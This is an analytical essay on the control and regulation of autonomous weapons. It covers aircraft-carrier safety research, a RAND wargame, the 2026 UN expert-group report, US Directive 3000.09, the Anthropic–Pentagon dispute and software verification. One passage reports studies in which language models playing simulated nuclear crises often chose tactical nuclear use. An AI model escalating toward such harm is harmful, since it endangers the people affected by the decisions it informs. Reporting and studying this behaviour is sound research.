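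In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's prediction, including American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents. They found that crews trained constantly, watched one another's work and reported small mistakes before these led to larger ones. When a decision was urgent, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Air traffic controllers and the staff of a nuclear power plant worked in somewhat similar ways.

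In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some of which safety measures had made worse, and thought the evidence favoured Perrow. The other side could fairly answer that none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say after a long safe period that the accident hasn't happened yet.

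The evidence from aircraft carriers is encouraging for autonomous weapons, but mainly for the work people do before launch. Well-run units can report faults, test updates and practise stopping a release. But much of a carrier's safety comes from people on deck who can see a problem and halt the operation, and nobody can do that for a weapon out of contact. Carrier crews also learn from thousands of real landings, while two hostile swarms may first interact in a war.

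### RAND's wargame

Researchers have little direct evidence of how rival autonomous systems would behave in a crisis, so they have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future conflict in East Asia. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give theirs.

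The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the game's moves. Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which puzzled the Americans. When this failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, the first loss of life in the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew. The game ended with the Americans considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

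RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the published moves are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The blockade confused the Americans because they couldn't see its purpose. The automatic missile defences didn't start the escalation, and the players who decided to sink the submarine apparently had time to deliberate.

RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. Different players might have made different choices, and the game used no real weapons, so the machines could only behave as the people in the game imagined. War on the Rocks, an American magazine on security, points out that a game played once or twice is valuable partly for how players reach their decisions. RAND's game is useful in this way because it shows how a signal can go wrong, but it can't show how often that would happen.

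Researchers have since run crisis games with language models as the players, which makes the games easier to repeat. The models made strategic decisions and did not control weapons. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models made the choices in simulated nuclear crises. League and Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of those simulations. They also tried three versions of their own game. The models found ways to avoid war in the first two, and used nuclear weapons in earnest only after one side was given the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its terms. The cause of the difference from Payne's results is unclear, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the models describe their moves freely instead of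 choosing from a menu. Repeating a game with one model doesn't remove that model's biases, since every copy shares them.

### Could machines make escalation less likely?

When a country loses a drone, no crew dies, so it has one less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it much harder to call off the strike if a crew had died.

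RAND's findings partly support this. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, RAND considered escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The advantage therefore comes from replacing crews, which remotely piloted drones do just as well as autonomous ones, so the findings don't support letting machines choose their targets.

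Unmanned craft are also more tempting to attack. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft near the drone, and in RAND's game China attacked unmanned ships and aircraft first. If, for example, countries shot down drones four times as often as crewed aircraft, and each loss were a third as likely to lead to retaliation, retaliation would be a third more frequent. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is unclear whether removing crews makes escalation more or less likely.

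Designers could also program a drone never to fire first, and it wouldn't break that rule out of fear or anger. But Scharre warns that sending a fully autonomous armed drone on patrol before a war may mean delegating the decision to start one. If the drone mistakes a ship's manoeuvre for an attack and fires, killing sailors on board, their government will have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

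## What do states require, and do their armed forces meet it?

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, but no treaty specifies how much control people must keep over them. In September 2026 states produced only a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. The Group of Governmental Experts had worked on the text for almost three years and then cut much of it in the final week.

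### What the experts' report kept and lost

The cuts are easiest to see by comparison with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's draft of 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) The draft was provisional, because no part of it counted as agreed until all of it was. It would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also called for states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

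A week after the Group adopted its final report, delegates at a preparatory meeting described what remained in it. Their statements are in the UN's machine-generated transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, as participants described it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
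| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Dropped |
| Legal reviews after modifications | Needed if targeting or effects change significantly | Dropped |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Dropped |
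| Bias | States should prevent and reduce it | Kept |
| Responsibility | Can't pass to a machine | Kept |

Some of the cuts came very late. Türkiye's delegate was commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, and the following week Norway and France listed mission parameters among the omissions. The paragraph against making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully was removed a day earlier. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

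The lost prohibition on unpredictable effects matters most for control. Its removal doesn't make such attacks lawful. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the final session, argued that the paragraph reflected the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. But a weapon reviewer who wants to reject a munition because its effects are unpredictable now has to argue from general rules instead of citing a sentence that 128 states accepted about autonomous weapons.

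Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" also disappeared. The December draft didn't contain them, but the drafts of June and July 2026 did, so states added them and took them out again within about nine months. Brazil's delegate was therefore mistaken in saying that references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been in all the earlier versions. According to In den Bosch, some delegations objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The objection is fair for "predictability", which can refer to a weapon's mechanism or to the outcome of an attack, but the Group could have defined it.

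In their place, the report requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". In den Bosch changed this wording during the last week because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure. The change could matter a good deal in practice, because an engineer who has studied a munition for a year may understand its effects over farmland even if the commander who releases it there does not.

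It is less clear how much remains of the limits on target, time and area. During the final session, the ICRC pointed out that that week's draft required only that users "can" impose such limits. It also asked the Group to restore the mention of the number of attacks, which had already been removed. Norway said afterwards that the adopted report lists only some of the measures needed for human control. The ICRC said the report mostly restates general principles and doesn't give the specific guidance developers and users need.

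Even the December draft set no maximum for any of the limits, so in that respect it would have been easy to satisfy. The radar-hunting munition over the farmland with the clinic is limited to one type of target, half an hour, 25 square kilometres and a single warhead, but an army could equally have set limits of 1,000 square kilometres and a week. Only the prohibition on effects that users can't anticipate and limit would have required the commander to ask whether the chosen limits suited the place.

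The ICRC also wanted to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank rarely changes its status, whereas a bus that was carrying soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it. States had considered this restriction in earlier drafts but removed it before the final session. It would have ruled out some of the hardest cases, though it wouldn't have protected the clinic from a munition that dives on a military radar truck parked beside it.

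### Does control have to be constant?

Several governments feared that the phrase "human judgement and control" would oblige them to supervise a weapon for as long as it operated. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The delegate argued that a duty to give effect to human judgement "throughout the operation" would be impossible to carry out and would contradict the idea of autonomy. Israel's delegate said that people may also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the system.

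The Group responded by reversing the order of the words to "control and human judgment", which requires only the judgement to be human. Israel and the United Kingdom welcomed this, and the British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Portugal had insisted that control is inherently human. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text explained that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh's delegate worried more that the phrase "directly or indirectly" might let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

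Just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law, according to the UN transcript. The delegate added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Like Türkiye, the ICRC doesn't demand constant control, the point governments seemed most anxious about. Its delegate told the Group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC does consider limits on targets, time and area necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, whereas Canada's delegate said that such measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together.

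Singapore's example is good evidence against a universal duty of live supervision, but it doesn't show that the other measures should be optional. A ship's crew can easily restrict a defensive gun to incoming missiles, a small area and times of danger. The case for compulsory limits is stronger for weapons that search over land, and Singapore's example isn't relevant to those.

The ICRC goes further and wants states to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire these weapons if anyone develops them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit them, along with any autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control, and to regulate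 the rest. The adopted elements don't include a ban on weapons that target people.

### Two more years of talks

Governments also disagree about whether new rules are needed. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war seeks to limit. The delegate said that human control was important for obeying the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. That makes a requirement for human control almost impossible to break, because a state accused of too little control can reply that it has chosen a different form.

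The United States praised the new paragraphs on human judgement but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. Its delegate suggested a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In a short statement, China supported the further development of rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria's delegate responded to the calls for more discussion by saying that only negotiations with a clear aim, not another round of deliberation, would settle what the Group had left open.

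Support for negotiations had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour, 66 of them parties to the convention. By early September, Human Rights Watch reported 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That is a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block any decision.

Before the Review Conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The attempt failed, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). States instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, so it could still be either a binding protocol or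 a non-binding document.

The verb was a compromise. The conference president said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate.

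Accounts of who was responsible vary. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a way to reach consensus. It lists European and NATO states among those that supported or were open to a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among the opponents of binding rules. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless perhaps some governments would eventually accept a protocol but would not commit to negotiating one now. The article also lists China among the states open to a protocol, but that does not mean China would accept any particular limit.

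States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as a group of them did for cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The objection is serious, because the treaty would mainly bind the armies least likely to use such weapons soon. But consensus gives the advanced states a veto over the content, and the September text shows how they use it. A treaty among willing states would at least set a standard that others could adopt later, although the recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty show that states may leave when they feel threatened.

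### The American standard

The most specific rules are national, because there is no international instrument yet. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgement concerns how, when, where and why people employ the weapon, and that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person need not approve each attack, so the radar munition over an empty desert could meet this standard without any link to its commander. Whether it met the standard over the farmland would depend on what the Department's officials considered appropriate there.

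Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Developers must test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from these reviews, which the deputy secretary of defense can also waive for urgent military need.

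The directive mainly governs design and approval. A munition might pass both reviews, and a commander might still release it over a valley with too much civilian traffic. The law of war and the rules of engagement for that operation would have to prevent this.

The Department can also rewrite its own directive, though a law passed in December 2023 requires it to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. The 2023 version was still in use in late February 2026, when OpenAI published parts of an agreement with the Pentagon that cited it.

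### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That agreement followed a dispute about who should decide which uses of AI are acceptable. In early 2026 the Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement of 26 February that such weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current AI models weren't reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Department improve their reliability. Earlier the same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the Department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it wouldn't let a company dictate how it made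 operational decisions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither of these early rulings decided how much human control a weapon needs.

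If both sides meant what they said, they agreed that these models should not yet select and attack targets by themselves, but disagreed about whether a contract should forbid it. The Department reasonably argued that elected governments, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. But the company that builds a model may know better than anyone how it fails, and weapon reviewers need its warnings about reliability. A contract is still a weak safeguard, because a supplier can rarely see what happens on classified networks, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor. One company's refusal also has little effect on the small recognition programs that drones carry, because recognising a truck doesn't require a large language model.

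### How could anyone check the software?

An inspector can count missiles or measure a warhead, but two drones that look identical may run different programs. One may require an operator to mark the target, while the other selects targets itself. A technician could turn the first into the second with a software update that takes a few minutes.

Suppose inspectors examine 30 drones chosen at random from a stock of 1,000. (The figures here and in the examples below are illustrative.) If 100 of the drones carry prohibited software, and the inspectors can recognise it, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 carry it, the chance is about 26%. Even an inspection that finds nothing is evidence only about the software on the drones that day.

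A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, would help with part of this. Almost any change to the file produces a different code. A state could deposit the fingerprint of the version that passed its trials, and inspectors could later check that a drone carries the same version without reading the program. This protects secrets, which matters because Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data. But the fingerprint doesn't show how the software behaves, and inspectors would need a way to read it without relying on the drone's own software, which could give a false result.

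Logs can show what happened in a particular attack. A useful log would include the software version, the sensor data behind the choice of target, any commands from the operator and when the link was working. A munition that destroys itself also destroys its log, unless it has already sent the data back, which it can't do if it is jammed. So the most dependable record is the one people make before launch, which covers the target profile, the area, the hours and what the commander knew about civilians.

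Such a record would allow outsiders to check some limits without seeing any software. If the record required the search to end by 14:30, and the munition struck a lorry at 14:50, 8 kilometres outside the permitted area, it broke both limits. Videos, witnesses and craters often show when and where a strike happened. It is much harder to check whether the software had good grounds for classifying the lorry as a tank. Limits on time and area are therefore easier to verify, as well as to enforce, than limits on target type.

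An army could write the record after the strike. To guard against this, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's records with a neutral body and hand over the records themselves only if there was an investigation. The neutral body could then tell whether anyone had altered the records since the deposit, but not whether the army had left something out. It also couldn't force the army to hand anything over.

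Investigations depend on this kind of cooperation. The December draft required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate the law, which leaves each armed force to investigate itself. France said after the adoption that the practical side of accountability still needed work. The existing protocol on mines goes a little further by requiring annual reports, but it gives nobody a right to inspect. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no state has ever done so. Because of procedural disagreements, the November conference did not review how states were carrying out the weapons convention they already have.

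The form of a rule affects what investigators have to prove. The September characterization depends on what a weapon can do, so a captured drone with a working computer may be enough to show that it falls within the category. To show that someone used it outside its permitted area or hours, investigators also need evidence about the particular attack. Ukrainian investigators could examine the code from the drones at Zaporizhzhia partly because the on-board computer wasn't encrypted, which Russia could easily change.

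### What is known about practice

For most of these requirements, outsiders can't tell whether armed forces meet them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. This makes every standard that concerns judgement hard to check, because the wreckage can look the same whether the commander studied the area for days or didn't look at it.

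More is known about the conditions for compliance than about compliance itself. The American directive relies on rigorous testing, and cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office have left fewer people to check that testing. The cuts are a reason to doubt compliance, but they don't show that any particular autonomous weapon failed to meet the directive. To show that, outsiders would need to know which weapons went through the senior reviews, which received waivers and what the testers found. A US law of December 2024 requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but Congress doesn't have to publish them.

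The drones without a radio link that Russia has sent into Ukraine would be hard to reconcile with a duty to intervene during an attack, but Russia has accepted no such duty. It says that human control matters and that states may choose its form. On that view, loading a list of coordinates or target types before take-off would count as control. It is more useful to ask whether Russian crews had enough information about the people near the target, but there is hardly any public evidence about that. Such evidence is similarly scarce for the Ukrainian drones that reportedly selected targets in Crimea.

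Governments could fill part of the gap without disclosing their software. They could publish how many autonomous weapons they have approved, what limits they normally set on area and time, and how many wrong engagements they have investigated. The exchanges of practice that the United States proposed would be a start, but they would be voluntary, and states would presumably share less if they had more to hide.

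### Do armies want predictable weapons anyway?

Commanders have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that work as intended. A munition that attacks a tractor can't then be used against a tank. One that attacks friendly troops is worse, and soldiers who have seen this happen may refuse to work near such weapons. A drone that fires on the wrong ship could start an unintended war. These are good reasons to think armies will reject the least predictable weapons even without a treaty.

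But an army's interest in efficiency mostly protects its own side. Suppose a munition costs $20,000 and the military vehicles it targets cost $1 million each. If only one attack in four hits a military vehicle, the army pays $80,000 for each one it destroys, which is an excellent bargain financially even though three-quarters of the attacks are wrong. The army will care about those errors if its own lorries are in the area. If only the enemy's civilians are there, the errors harm people whose losses don't appear in the army's budget. An army that takes the law seriously will count those losses anyway, but because of the law rather than its interest in efficiency.

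Competition weakens the restraint further. If an army spends six more months on trials, an enemy that skips them has an advantage during those months, and under jamming the advantage may be large. Each side can expect the other to reason this way, so each has a motive to field its weapons early, even if both would prefer that neither did. Brazil's ambassador complained in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and in Ukraine it may also be moving faster than testing.

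States took the word "predictability" out of their own text, although a rule requiring predictable weapons should be easy to accept if armies want such weapons anyway. Some of the resistance was about legal drafting. Governments may also want predictable weapons in general, but want to be free to use one whose predictability is in doubt in an emergency, without having to justify it to other states. A mutual rule could relieve some of the pressure to field weapons early, but only if each side could see whether the other was following it. Governments that won't share code, records or test results make such a rule harder to rely on, including for themselves.
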